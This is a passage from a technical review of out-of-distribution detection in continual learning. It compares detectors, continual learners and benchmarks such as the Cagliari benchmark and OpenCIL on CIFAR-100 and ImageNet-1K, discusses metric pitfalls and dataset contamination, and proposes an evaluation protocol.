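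*An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) instead aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong if each flag counts as a discovery. Its algorithm, g-LOND, uses p-values, which measure how unusual each input would be if it were known. Calculating these requires a good description of the known inputs' scores, so missing or outdated data from old tasks would cause problems here too.

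People who check the flags can also help correct the threshold. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), experts label every flagged input and a small random share of accepted inputs. If they check 5% of accepted inputs and find three unknown ones, the system can estimate that it accepted about 60 unknown inputs in total. It then sets the threshold using a cautious upper estimate of the share of unknown inputs it accepts.

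*ASAT* (2025) updates the scoring function as well as the threshold. Its guarantee assumes that the experts' labels are correct and the data do not shift, and the paper suggests restarting the method after a shift. In a continual learner, every new task changes the network and the set of unknown classes, so the method would have to restart and collect new labels each time.

### From a flag to a new class

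After the detector flags an input, a person or an algorithm has to assign it to a class before the learner can train on it. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes a system that passes image regions with unknown objects to a human annotator, who labels some of them with the classes of the next task. The labelled images then become part of that task's training data.

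**OpenHAIV** replaces the annotator with clustering. Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHAIV*, describe three steps:

1. Apply an OOD detector to a mixture of unlabelled known and unknown images.
2. Group the flagged images by their features, for example with K-means, and treat each group as a new class.
3. Train the network on these classes with a continual learning method.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on satellite and aerial images. The network first learned 94 classes from labelled data, reaching 91.3% accuracy, and then had to learn another 95 from unlabelled data. The table shows its accuracy on all 189 classes after the second stage.

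| Detector | LwF | EWC | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| MaxLogit | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to known images among the supposedly new classes. That is plausible, but forgetting and poor clustering would also lower accuracy, and the experiment does not separate these causes. A comparison with correct labels for the same 95 classes would show how much the automatic labelling lowers accuracy. K-means also requires the number of groups in advance, which is usually unknown outside an experiment.

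MaxLogit's reported detection accuracy was 90.6% on known images and 63.9% on unknown ones. If these are the shares it identified correctly, about 36% of unknown images never reached the clustering step. With 10,000 known and 100 unknown images, the same rates would produce 940 false alarms and 64 correct flags, and most of the resulting clusters would probably consist of known classes.

**REAL-OW** detects objects within images and stores no old examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REAL-OW*, train it on four tasks of 20 classes each, with labels only for the current task's classes. The network proposes many regions that match no labelled object. Some contain unknown objects and others only background, so REAL-OW gives each region a score:

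$$S(x) = e^{-d(x)}, \qquad d(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{1 + 0.1\ln(1+|\Sigma|)}$$

The numerator is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features of known objects. The denominator increases as those features spread out, which happens when the network trains without old examples. REAL-OW uses the score as a partial "unknown" label for the region during training. After the first task, REAL-OW found 25.5% of unknown objects with this score and 10.8% without it.

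After the third task, REAL-OW found 29.6% of unknown objects on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, the best results in the comparison. Missing labels only partly explain why it missed the rest, because a detector trained with correct labels for unknown objects found just 32.9% after the first task. Zhang and colleagues also count the unknown objects that the system mistook for known ones, but they do not report how many of its "unknown" detections were correct.

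**MAND**, the activity-recognition network mentioned earlier, combines a wearable camera, a gyroscope and an accelerometer. Its familiarity score relies on a buffer of 320 examples:

1. After each task, run the buffered examples through the updated network and store the logits for each sensor.
2. For a new input, find the distance from each sensor's logits to the nearest stored ones. Rescale it by the mean and standard deviation of such distances among the stored examples.
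3. Add the sensors' logits to the network's main logits, with more weight on sensors whose distances are small.
4. Take the largest combined logit and subtract penalties for large distances and for disagreement between the sensors.

The rescaling adjusts the distances to the current network, but the scale of the largest logit can still change, so a fixed threshold could become outdated.

Im and colleagues tested MAND on 32 activities. With two new activities per task, its FPR95 was 55.3%, compared with 63.9% for the best alternative. With 10,000 known and 100 unknown inputs, that difference would raise the share of flags that are correct from about 6.7% to 8.2%.

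Neither MAND nor REAL-OW creates new classes from the inputs it flags. In both, the next task comes with labels for its classes, whether or not the detector flagged those classes earlier. Their results therefore measure detection and learning, but not how detection errors affect the classes learned later.

Once the network has learned a class, the detector must stop flagging it. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (2025) uses a ratio to compare how well an input fits an OOD distribution with how well it fits the most likely known class. When the network learns a new class, that class joins the comparison, so its members no longer look unfamiliar. This doesn't require retraining the OOD part of the detector.

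### What happens to wrong flags

When humans label the flagged inputs, a false alarm takes up an annotator's time but can still be useful. The annotator labels the input with its known class, and the system can add the labelled input to the replay buffer. This could help reduce forgetting, since old classes cause many of the false alarms. In the earlier example, however, annotators would have to check 500 known inputs to find 20 unknown ones.

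Automatic labelling can make the error permanent. If the detector wrongly flags some fox images and the clustering step groups them as a new class, the network trains on foxes under two labels. It may then assign more foxes to the new class, which counts as forgetting the old one. REAL-OW carries a similar risk. Objects from earlier tasks have no labels in the new training images, so the network may learn to treat some of them as unknown.

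When the detector accepts an unknown input, the system assigns it to a known class and the annotator never sees it. In the earlier example, the system would have to learn the new classes from the 20 inputs that looked least familiar, without the 80 that looked more like known classes. Randomly checking 5% of accepted inputs would recover about four of those 80, but would also require labelling another 475 known ones.

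## How a fair benchmark is set up

Two papers can report very different AUROC figures for the same detector on the same continual learner if they use different OOD images, test at different points in the task sequence, or average the results differently. Researchers mainly take OOD images either from classes in tasks the network has not learned yet (a future-class test) or from other datasets (an external-dataset test).

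### One run of the Cagliari benchmark

The benchmark of Gupta and colleagues has no official name, but most of its authors work at the University of Cagliari, so "Cagliari benchmark" is a convenient label. It is a future-class test. Each run combines a continual learner, a detector and, optionally, a training-time method. With replay, PixMix and ten tasks, a run goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and split them into ten tasks of ten classes. Each task has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.
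2. Train a ResNet-32, a small image network, on the first task for 200 passes, with PixMix altering the images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten after passes 60, 120 and 170.
3. Calibrate the detector on the current task's data if it has settings or stored statistics to update.
4. Measure accuracy on the test images of the known classes. Then compare their familiarity scores with those of the test images from all later tasks.
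5. Update the 2,000-image replay buffer and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next task.
6. Average the AUROC and FPR95 over the steps. Repeat the whole run with two other class orders and random seeds.

The versions with 5 and 20 tasks work the same way. The benchmark covers 15 continual learners and 14 detectors, which makes 210 combinations. Adding each of three training-time methods to six of the learners gives 18 more trained models and 252 more combinations, for a total of 462. All 14 detectors can score the same trained network, so a given class order and number of tasks requires only 33 training runs, plus one for the reference model trained on all data so far.

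A continual learner and a training-time method sometimes interfere with each other, for example because both change the same part of a training step. In these cases, Gupta and colleagues reorder the operations or adapt the training-time method. They try to leave the learner's own procedure intact so that the comparison still tests the learner as its designers described it.

### One run of OpenCIL

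OpenCIL, the benchmark of Miao and colleagues, is an external-dataset test that splits CIFAR-100 into tasks of 5, 10 or 20 classes and ImageNet-1K into tasks of 50, 100 or 200. The buffer holds 2,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for ImageNet-1K, which is 20 per class in both cases once all the classes have been introduced. The networks are ResNet-32 and the larger ResNet-18.

After each task, OpenCIL freezes the continual learner. It then applies one of nine detectors directly or uses one of six training-time methods to train a separate detection head. Four learners and 15 methods give 60 combinations, to which Miao and colleagues added their own method, BER. Each combination faces six OOD datasets:

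| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Near | CIFAR-10 (10,000 images), TinyImageNet (7,498) | ImageNet-O (2,000), iNaturalist (10,000), OpenImage-O (15,869), Species (10,000) |
| Far | MNIST (10,000), Texture (5,640), SVHN (26,032), Places365 (33,773) | MNIST (10,000), Texture (5,640) |

Near datasets differ from the known classes mainly in what they show. Far datasets usually also look different overall, as MNIST's handwritten digits do. The near and far labels do not reliably predict how hard a dataset is to detect. With iCaRL trained on CIFAR-100, the energy score had an AUROC of 70.7% on CIFAR-10, a near dataset, but 62.6% and 56.2% on two far datasets, SVHN's house numbers and Texture.

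The main results average over all six OOD datasets. Two of the six are near-OOD for CIFAR-100, and four are for ImageNet-1K. A difference between the two averages therefore partly reflects the choice of OOD images, so separate figures for each dataset are more informative.

### Which images to treat as unfamiliar

Udayangani and colleagues evaluated TA-KAN with a narrower future-class test that uses only the next task's classes as OOD inputs. The table compares the three designs on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks.

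| | Cagliari benchmark | OpenCIL | Udayangani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | All later classes | Six other datasets | The next task's classes |
| OOD images, first test | 9,000 | 9,294 | 1,000 |
| OOD images, last test | 1,000 | 92,943 | 1,000 |
| Tests the finished model | No | Yes | No |

Future-class tests suit the combined system, which should flag a class before learning it and accept it afterwards. All images also come from one dataset, so a detector cannot succeed merely by detecting a different image style. But no OOD classes remain after the last task, so this setup never tests detection on the final model, which has learned all ten tasks and had the most opportunity to forget.

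The OOD classes also change from step to step. In the Cagliari benchmark, the first test uses 90 unfamiliar classes and the ninth uses ten. If the AUROC is lower in the ninth test, the network may have become worse at detecting OOD inputs, or the last ten classes may resemble the known ones more closely. Comparing the network at each step with a model trained on all the data so far helps separate the two explanations, because that model is tested on the same classes but doesn't undergo the usual forgetting.

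When the class order is random, testing on only the next task gives the same expected AUROC and FPR95 at each step as testing on all future classes, because the next task is a random sample of those classes. The result is noisier, however, because it depends on fewer classes. After the first of ten tasks, the next task contains ten unfamiliar classes, while the Cagliari benchmark uses all 90 that remain. After the ninth, the two tests are identical because only one task is left.

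External datasets avoid these problems because they are never part of the training sequence. They can be used to test the finished model, and they can provide the same kinds of unfamiliar images at every step. However, their images differ in style from the training images, which can make them easier to detect than a new class from the same source.

A benchmark can hold back some classes from the main dataset and use them as out-of-distribution examples. If the model learns 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, the other 20 remain unfamiliar throughout and match the known images in style. This leaves fewer classes for training, so the sequence must be shorter or the tasks smaller.

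### The ratio of known to unknown inputs

In the ten-task Cagliari benchmark, the ratio of ID to OOD images runs from 1:9 after the first task to 9:1 after the ninth. OpenCIL keeps the ratio constant by using more OOD images as the number of known classes grows. At step $t$ of $T$, it uses

$$n_t = n\,\frac{t}{T}$$

images from an OOD dataset that contains $n$. For SVHN, this means 2,603 images after the first of ten tasks and 26,032 after the last.

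Gupta and colleagues criticise OpenCIL as unrealistic for using equal proportions of ID and OOD data. According to the preprint, however, the proportions are constant over the steps but rarely equal, ranging from one OOD image per 25 ID images for ImageNet-O to 3.4 OOD images per ID image for Places365. The Cagliari benchmark itself reaches a 1:1 ratio after the fifth of ten tasks.

The ratio of ID to OOD inputs does not affect the expected AUROC or FPR95. AUROC compares a random ID input with a random OOD input, so doubling the number of OOD images of the same kind doubles both the number of pairs that the detector ranks correctly and the number it ranks wrongly. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs above a threshold that depends only on the ID inputs.

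The number of OOD images does affect precision in the statistical sense, meaning how much the measured FPR95 varies between samples. If its true value is $p$, the standard error with $n$ independently sampled OOD images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 OOD datasets. For all eight networks, the average FPR95 over the samples was within 0.13 points of the value for the full dataset. OpenCIL's scaling therefore makes its early measurements less precise. With ten tasks, the first test on ImageNet-O uses 200 images, so the standard error can reach 3.5 points. With 20 tasks, the first test uses 100 images, and the standard error can reach 5 points.

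Measures based on the share of flags that are correct depend on the ratio of OOD to ID images. Suppose a detector flags 50% of OOD images and 5% of ID images at every step of the ten-task Cagliari benchmark. After the first task, it flags 4,500 OOD images and 50 ID images, so 98.9% of its flags are correct. After the ninth, it flags 500 OOD images and 450 ID images, so only 52.6% are correct, although the detector is no worse.

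Average precision, which OpenCIL reports alongside AUROC and FPR95, summarises this share over all thresholds. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test, but its AUROC is always 50%. The results for iCaRL with MSP and 20 tasks show this effect. The table includes the average share of OOD images, calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Known classes | OOD datasets | Share of OOD images | AUROC | Average precision |
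|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 46% | 67.2% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 59% | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 15% | 61.8% | 22.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 13% | 62.0% | 20.0% |

On CIFAR-100, near and far datasets have almost the same AUROC, but their average precision differs by 14 points. On ImageNet-1K, AUROC falls by only about five points, while average precision falls by 40 to 57. The criticism of OpenCIL's ratio therefore applies to average precision but not to its other two detection measures.

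A benchmark can use all its OOD images at every step and still describe a realistic mixture. If $\pi$ is the expected share of OOD inputs in use, $r$ the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and $a$ the share of ID inputs that it flags, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

Readers can then insert a value of $\pi$ that suits their application, such as the 1% in the earlier example of an analyst checking flags.

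### What averages hide

An average over the sequence can hide how well the final model performs. Suppose one detector's AUROC falls from 80% to 75%, 70%, 65% and 60% over five tests, while another's stays at 70%. Both average 70%, but the second is ten points better at the end. Udayangani and colleagues report both final and average results, and which version of their method scores better sometimes depends on the measure. Plotting the results at every step and stating the final value separately avoids having to choose between the two measures.

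Old classes often have a higher false-alarm rate than new ones, but pooling all known classes hides the difference. A benchmark can reveal it by applying one threshold to all tasks and reporting the false-alarm rate for each. To study recency bias, Udayangani and colleagues instead used each task in turn as the only ID data, which measures how many OOD inputs the detector would accept if the threshold were set for that task alone.

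Forgotten inputs, which the network once classified correctly but now gets wrong, need to be scored separately. Both large benchmarks count a flag on such an input as a false alarm, even though the flag is helpful. Aljundi and colleagues' split into known, forgotten and unknown inputs shows these cases separately, but it requires a record of which images the network once classified correctly.

A simpler measure is the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. For example, a network might classify 600 of 1,000 ID inputs correctly, and a detector might flag 50 of the 1,000. The system still gives 600 correct answers if all 50 were misclassified, but only 550 if all 50 were classified correctly. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases, so AUROC and FPR95 alone cannot show which detector is more useful.

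### Equal budgets

Learners with the same buffer of 2,000 images can still use different amounts of memory, because some also store extra networks. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, and a ResNet-32 has about 464,000 weights of four bytes each, so one extra network takes as much space as about 600 images. After ten tasks, DynamicER has nine extra feature extractors, which take as much space as about 5,400 images if they are not compressed, far more than the buffer.

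A fair comparison would set a limit in bytes for everything a system keeps between tasks, including images, extra weights and the detector's statistics. It could also show results at several limits, because the best use of memory may change with the amount available. Computation needs its own limit, since some methods train extra heads or run an image through the network several times.

Unequal memory can put a new method at a disadvantage. Udayangani and colleagues gave MORE a buffer of 1,000 images, while their own method, TA-KAN, had none. TA-KAN's lead over MORE is therefore more impressive than it would be with equal buffers, though the comparison provides little evidence about which method would use a buffer better.

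Tuning is harder to equalise across methods. For TA-KAN, Udayangani and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the minimum curve width from three values, except in the 40-task setting, where they set it to 0.25. For other methods, they kept the original settings where possible. Those settings may not suit a different network or dataset, so a new method can have an advantage because its designers tuned it for the test. Giving each method the same number of tuning trials would reduce this advantage.

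A detector tuned on examples of the OOD test data can look far better than it would be in use, as Lee and colleagues' results for Mahalanobis distance showed. Choosing the best detector after seeing the test results also makes performance look better, though usually by less. Gupta and colleagues do this in a plot of accuracy against AUROC that shows each learner with its best detector. The plot shows what each learner can achieve, but a user who has to choose a detector in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

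### Class order

The order in which a network learns classes affects its results even when everything else stays the same. In the Cagliari results with ten tasks, the final accuracy of the reference model trained on all data so far had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points over three class orders, because the model always ended with the same 100 classes. Its AIA had a standard deviation of 1.18 points, because that average includes the early steps, which are easier or harder depending on which classes come first.

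Three orders leave considerable uncertainty. BiC's AIA was 62.0% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly ±4.5 points if the results are normally distributed. Detection can vary even more when few classes serve as OOD inputs. For the standard RBF head on ImageNet-R, Udayangani and colleagues report an FPR95 standard deviation of 1.3 points with 5 tasks, 3.1 with 10 and 7.8 with 20. The next task has 40 classes in the 5-task setting but only 10 in the 20-task setting, which may explain part of the increase.

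Testing every method on the same orders allows a more sensitive comparison. If one detector scores 70%, 74% and 78% on three orders and another scores 71%, 75% and 79%, the second is one point better every time, even though each detector's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. Udayangani and colleagues use the same orders for all methods, but their tables give averages rather than the differences in each trial, so readers cannot tell how consistent the small leads are.

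### Known objects in the OOD images

OOD datasets can contain images of known classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the benchmark counts this as an error. In a 2023 study that introduced an OOD dataset called NINCO, researchers drew 400 images from each of 11 popular OOD datasets and removed all that contained an object from an ImageNet-1k class. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared detection on the full datasets with detection on these cleaned samples. Five of the datasets also appear in OpenCIL:

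| Dataset | Images left out of 400 | FPR95, full dataset | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Texture | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |

Cleaning lowered the average FPR95 across all 11 datasets from 22.6% to 12.2%. These figures come from one strong network, EVA02-L, using the best of 21 detectors for each version of each dataset. Some cleaned samples contain only about 150 images, so the differences for individual datasets are uncertain, but the FPR95 fell on all of them.

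In a continual learner, the same contamination can look like a loss of detection ability. Suppose 10% of the images in an OOD dataset show classes from the training sequence, spread evenly over ten tasks, and the detector always accepts 95% of images of known classes and 30% of images of unfamiliar ones. After the first task, 1% of the dataset shows known classes, and the measured FPR95 is 30.7%. After the tenth, those figures are 10% and 36.5%. The FPR95 rises even though the detector hasn't changed, because some images that were valid OOD inputs now belong to known classes.

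Miao and colleagues removed images that overlap with CIFAR-100 classes from two of their datasets, including 2,502 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet images. They removed overlaps with all 100 classes at once, so the remaining images are valid at every step. For ImageNet-1K, contamination probably has little effect on their current FPR95 figures, because most combinations accept about 90% of OOD images anyway, but it will matter more as detectors improve.

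### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Mislabelled images in a known dataset can also serve as OOD images. ReImageNet, which relabelled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these images to build Fi-ImageNet-1k, which they presented in September 2026. Two annotators judged each image independently, using a description from a language model, a reverse image search, and comparisons with similar known classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

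They confirmed 655 images as OOD, from 522 classes. Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet-1k class, 197 did show one. A single person's judgement that an image is OOD is therefore weak evidence.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than earlier OOD datasets. EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, which had also been checked for known objects. One reason is that the images entered ImageNet because people mistook each of them for a known class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed. The dataset therefore tests difficult cases and does not represent unfamiliar images in general.

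The images in Rozumnyi et al.'s dataset would suit a continual learner trained on ImageNet-1k. They come from the same collection as the known images, so style does little to distinguish the two. They also belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so they stay OOD even after the last task. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested only fixed networks and plan to release the dataset once their paper is accepted.

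Existing benchmarks that use the original validation labels count all 655 of these images as ID. A perfect detector would flag them, and they would make up about a quarter of the 2,500 false alarms that FPR95 allows on 50,000 images.

### Unknown classes in the pre-training and outlier data

A pre-trained network may have learned the "unknown" classes before continual learning begins. For example, all 200 classes in ImageNet-R are ImageNet classes, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet has trained on photographs of every class that later serves as OOD. Its features may separate these classes from the known ones better than they would separate classes that were absent from pre-training. Networks trained only on the task data, such as the ResNet-32 in the Cagliari benchmark, avoid this problem.

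The size of the effect is hard to isolate. In experiments by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet-1k averaged an FPR95 of 57.1% on the 14 other OOD datasets, while seven networks with broader pre-training averaged between 21.2% and 31.9%. But the ResNet50 was also the smallest network and had an older design. A direct test would be to pre-train the same network twice, with and without the unknown classes. Lin and colleagues left similar classes out of pre-training for this reason.

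Outlier Exposure creates another possible leak, because its outlier images may include future classes. CIFAR-100 and the 300,000 outlier images that Gupta and colleagues used both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures from the web. An overlap would raise the AUROC, and it might also make the affected classes harder to learn when their task arrives.

Gupta and colleagues may have used a common version of the 300,000 outlier images that excludes CIFAR classes, but they do not report a check for overlap. Such a check would involve comparing the outliers with all 100 classes, removing duplicates and images of the same kinds of object, and reporting the number removed. Repeating the test with outliers from an unrelated source would also be useful.

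### A protocol to follow

The following protocol for CIFAR-100 puts these choices together. The exact numbers are suggestions.

1. **Reserve unfamiliar classes.** CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in 20 groups of five related ones. Hold back one class from each group, and divide the other 80 into eight tasks of ten. Use five of the reserved classes for tuning and 15 for the final test.
2. **Check for overlap.** Remove images of all 100 classes from the external OOD datasets, the outlier data and any pre-training data. Have two people check a sample of what remains, and publish the list of removed images.
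3. **Set the budgets.** Fix the total memory in bytes, the training time and the number of tuning trials. Count everything that a method keeps between tasks, including any held-out images.
4. **Choose the settings.** Tune every method on the same two class orders with the five tuning classes, then leave the settings unchanged.
5. **Train on one task.** Allow access only to that task's data and whatever the method has stored. Update the detector under the same restriction.
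6. **Choose a threshold without test data.** Set aside 50 of the 500 training images per class for this purpose. Record the actual false-alarm rate and the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts at this threshold.
7. **Test detection.** Use all later classes, the 15 reserved classes, and the external datasets as three separate tests. After the eighth task, only the last two remain.
8. **Report each step.** Give the accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, the false-alarm rate for each earlier task, and the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. State the final values as well as the averages.
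9. **Include two references.** Run MSP on the same continual learner, and run every detector on a network trained on all data so far. Recompute any stored statistics for that network from all the data.
10. **Repeat with at least five new class orders.** Use the same orders for every method, and report the average difference between methods with its confidence interval.

The 15 reserved classes provide 1,500 test images, so the standard error of FPR95 due to image sampling is at most 1.3 percentage points. This does not include the uncertainty from having only 15 classes. Repeating the experiment with a different class reserved from each group would show how much the choice of classes affects the result.

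## What the two large comparisons found

Both the Cagliari benchmark and OpenCIL found that learners that classify more accurately are not always better at detecting OOD inputs. The two studies lead to different advice about which detector to use and whether to train for detection, partly because they treat the continual learner differently.

### How accurate the learners were

On CIFAR-100, Gupta and colleagues compared 15 continual learners with joint training, which retrains the model at every step on all the data seen so far. The table averages their results over sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tasks.

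| Learner | Approach | AIA | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Uses all data so far | 76.0% | 70.3% | 4.4% |
| BiC | Replay with corrected logits | 61.8% | 45.5% | 17.3% |
| DynamicER | New feature extractor per task, with replay | 59.8% | 41.3% | 31.2% |
| ER-ACE | Replay with a separate loss for new classes | 57.2% | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| DER | Replay of images and their old logits | 57.2% | 36.5% | 31.9% |
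| iCaRL | Replay, distillation and class means | 56.8% | 44.3% | 11.3% |
| IL2M | Replay with scores corrected from stored statistics | 54.7% | 34.9% | 36.8% |
| Replay | Plain replay | 54.7% | 34.6% | 36.7% |
| RAR | Replay with altered copies of stored images | 49.6% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| LwF | Distillation | 44.9% | 26.7% | 35.2% |
| MIR | Replay of the images most at risk of being forgotten | 44.9% | 32.7% | 16.7% |
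| GDumb | Training from scratch on the buffer alone | 35.0% | 18.9% | 17.3% |
| GEM | Limits on updates that would harm stored images | 32.4% | 9.9% | 43.8% |
| SI | Weight penalty | 26.7% | 10.4% | 76.8% |
| EWC | Weight penalty | 26.6% | 10.3% | 76.9% |
| A-GEM | A cheaper form of GEM | 26.5% | 10.3% | 76.6% |

DER here means Dark Experience Replay. The expanding network that Lin and colleagues call DER corresponds to DynamicER in this table.

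BiC came closest to joint training, but its AIA was 14 points lower and its final accuracy 25 points lower. The order of the other learners depends on the measure. iCaRL was fifth by AIA but second by final accuracy. The ranking also depends on the number of tasks. With five tasks, iCaRL had the highest final accuracy of the 15 learners (52.0%), but with 20 tasks it reached only 36.7%, compared with BiC's 41.5%.

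With EWC, the network forgot almost everything except the latest task. Its final accuracy was 17.3% with 5 tasks, 9.1% with 10 and 4.6% with 20. A network that classified the latest task perfectly and got everything else wrong would reach 20%, 10% and 5%. EWC's AIA with 10 tasks is higher than its final accuracy, at 25.6%, because AIA includes the early steps, when the latest task makes up a large share of the known classes. A network that always got 87% of the latest task right and everything else wrong would have an AIA of 25.5%.

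### Which detectors worked on them

Gupta and colleagues then paired each learner with 14 detectors. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy were the most reliable across learners, well ahead of Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax. The other eight were ODIN, ReAct, DICE, ViM, SHE, temperature scaling, and ASH and SCALE, which both reshape the network's activations.

Learners with a replay buffer generally had a higher AUROC than those that relied on regularisation alone. ER-ACE, RAR and MIR did relatively well with most detectors, while LwF, EWC and SI did poorly with all of them. Gupta and colleagues also paired each learner with its best detector and judged the pairs on accuracy and AUROC together. The most effective pairs used ER-ACE, DER, Replay, IL2M, iCaRL or BiC, especially with energy or MaxLogit.

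### Accuracy against detection

For six of the learners, Gupta and colleagues report the AUROC with each training-time method and the change that method caused. Subtracting the change gives the ordinary learner's AUROC. Each cell below lists the AIA and then the AUROC, both in percent, with MSP as the familiarity score.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 74.6 / 74.1 | 76.3 / 74.5 | 77.1 / 74.4 |
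| ER-ACE | 59.0 / 68.1 | 57.2 / 65.5 | 55.5 / 64.3 |
| Replay | 55.9 / 67.2 | 54.4 / 64.8 | 53.8 / 63.9 |
| BiC | 64.0 / 68.0 | 62.0 / 64.7 | 59.4 / 62.7 |
| iCaRL | 62.9 / 67.7 | 57.7 / 62.8 | 49.7 / 56.1 |
| LwF | 53.7 / 65.4 | 45.6 / 61.3 | 35.6 / 56.7 |
| DynamicER | 61.7 / 63.9 | 59.6 / 58.3 | 58.1 / 54.0 |

LwF detected OOD inputs better than DynamicER in all three sequences, although it was less accurate in each. With 20 tasks, its AIA was 22.5 points lower and its AUROC 2.7 points higher. Gupta and colleagues do not report how much these AUROC figures varied between class orders, but chance is a less likely explanation because the result was the same at every sequence length.

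DynamicER's detection also declined more than its accuracy when the number of tasks rose from 5 to 20. Its AUROC fell by 9.9 points and its AIA by only 3.6. The AUROC of joint training barely changed, so harder OOD inputs alone do not explain the drop. DynamicER keeps its old feature extractors, which may preserve what the network needs to tell known classes apart without keeping it more confident on known classes than on unknown ones. The experiments do not test this explanation.

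The table compares so few models that removing one can greatly change the apparent relationship between accuracy and detection. With ten tasks, the correlation between AIA and AUROC is 0.75 across all seven rows, 0.13 without joint training, and 0.71 when DynamicER is also left out.

### Is an accurate learner necessary?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is "necessary but not sufficient" for strong detection. It was not sufficient for DynamicER, which had the second-highest AIA of the 15 learners but the lowest AUROC in the table with 10 and 20 tasks.

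Calling accuracy necessary is a stronger claim, because it means no weak learner can detect well. MIR is a better counterexample than LwF, whose AUROC of 61.3% is too poor by most standards to refute the claim. With ten tasks, MIR's AIA of 45.2% was slightly lower than LwF's, yet Gupta and colleagues single it out as one of three learners with relatively strong detection. Plain replay, also with ten tasks, had the second-lowest AIA of the six learners in the table but the second-highest AUROC.

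If "strong" detection means matching joint training, the results are compatible with the claim, because no learner in the table did so without extra training. But a single reference model is weak evidence for the claim. Joint training also differs from the continual learners in more than accuracy, since it uses all the old images at every step.

OOD detection does not always require accuracy, since the detector on a frozen DINOv3 network described earlier did well without class labels.

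The results better support the narrower conclusion that learners which forget almost everything, such as EWC and SI, also detect poorly, but that accuracy is an unreliable guide to detection among learners with a replay buffer. A more direct test would be to vary the buffer size of a single learner and measure both accuracy and detection, because this would change how much the learner remembers without changing its method.

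### OpenCIL's main results

OpenCIL covers fewer learners but adds a larger dataset, ImageNet-1K. Besides iCaRL and BiC, Miao and colleagues tested WA, which rescales the weights of new classes to match those of old ones, and FOSTER, which adds a network module for each task and then compresses the model.

They applied nine detectors directly and also trained detection heads with LogitNorm, T2FNorm (which normalises features), AugMix and RegMixup (which alter or mix training images), and VOS and NPOS (which generate artificial outliers).

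With ten tasks, the learners' average AUROC ranged from 69% to 75% on CIFAR-100 and from 66% to 69% on ImageNet-1K. Their average FPR95 was 78% to 84% on CIFAR-100 and 89% to 90% on ImageNet-1K, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the typical combination also accepted about four in five unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100 and nine in ten on ImageNet-1K.

In the preprint, the average for trained heads includes Miao and colleagues' own method, BER. The table separates it from the other six:

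| Dataset | Learner | AIA | AUROC, nine direct detectors | AUROC, six trained heads | AUROC, BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | iCaRL | 60.1% | 69.1% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BiC | 61.7% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | WA | 65.9% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FOSTER | 66.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | iCaRL | 44.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | BiC | 49.6% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 71.9% |
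| ImageNet-1K | WA | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | FOSTER | 52.3% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

Without BER, the trained heads still have a higher average AUROC than the direct detectors in seven of the eight rows. The lead is 2.3 points for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 and less than two points in the other six. In the remaining row, WA on CIFAR-100, the trained heads trail by 1.3 points.

Higher accuracy does not reliably mean better detection here either. On CIFAR-100, the two most accurate learners, WA and FOSTER, also detected best, but on ImageNet-1K, WA was 2.6 points more accurate than BiC and its AUROC was more than two points lower with both groups of methods. FOSTER's good results suggest that adding network modules does not necessarily harm detection, despite what DynamicER's results might imply. However, the two benchmarks use different OOD images.

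### Why the best parts may not make the best pair

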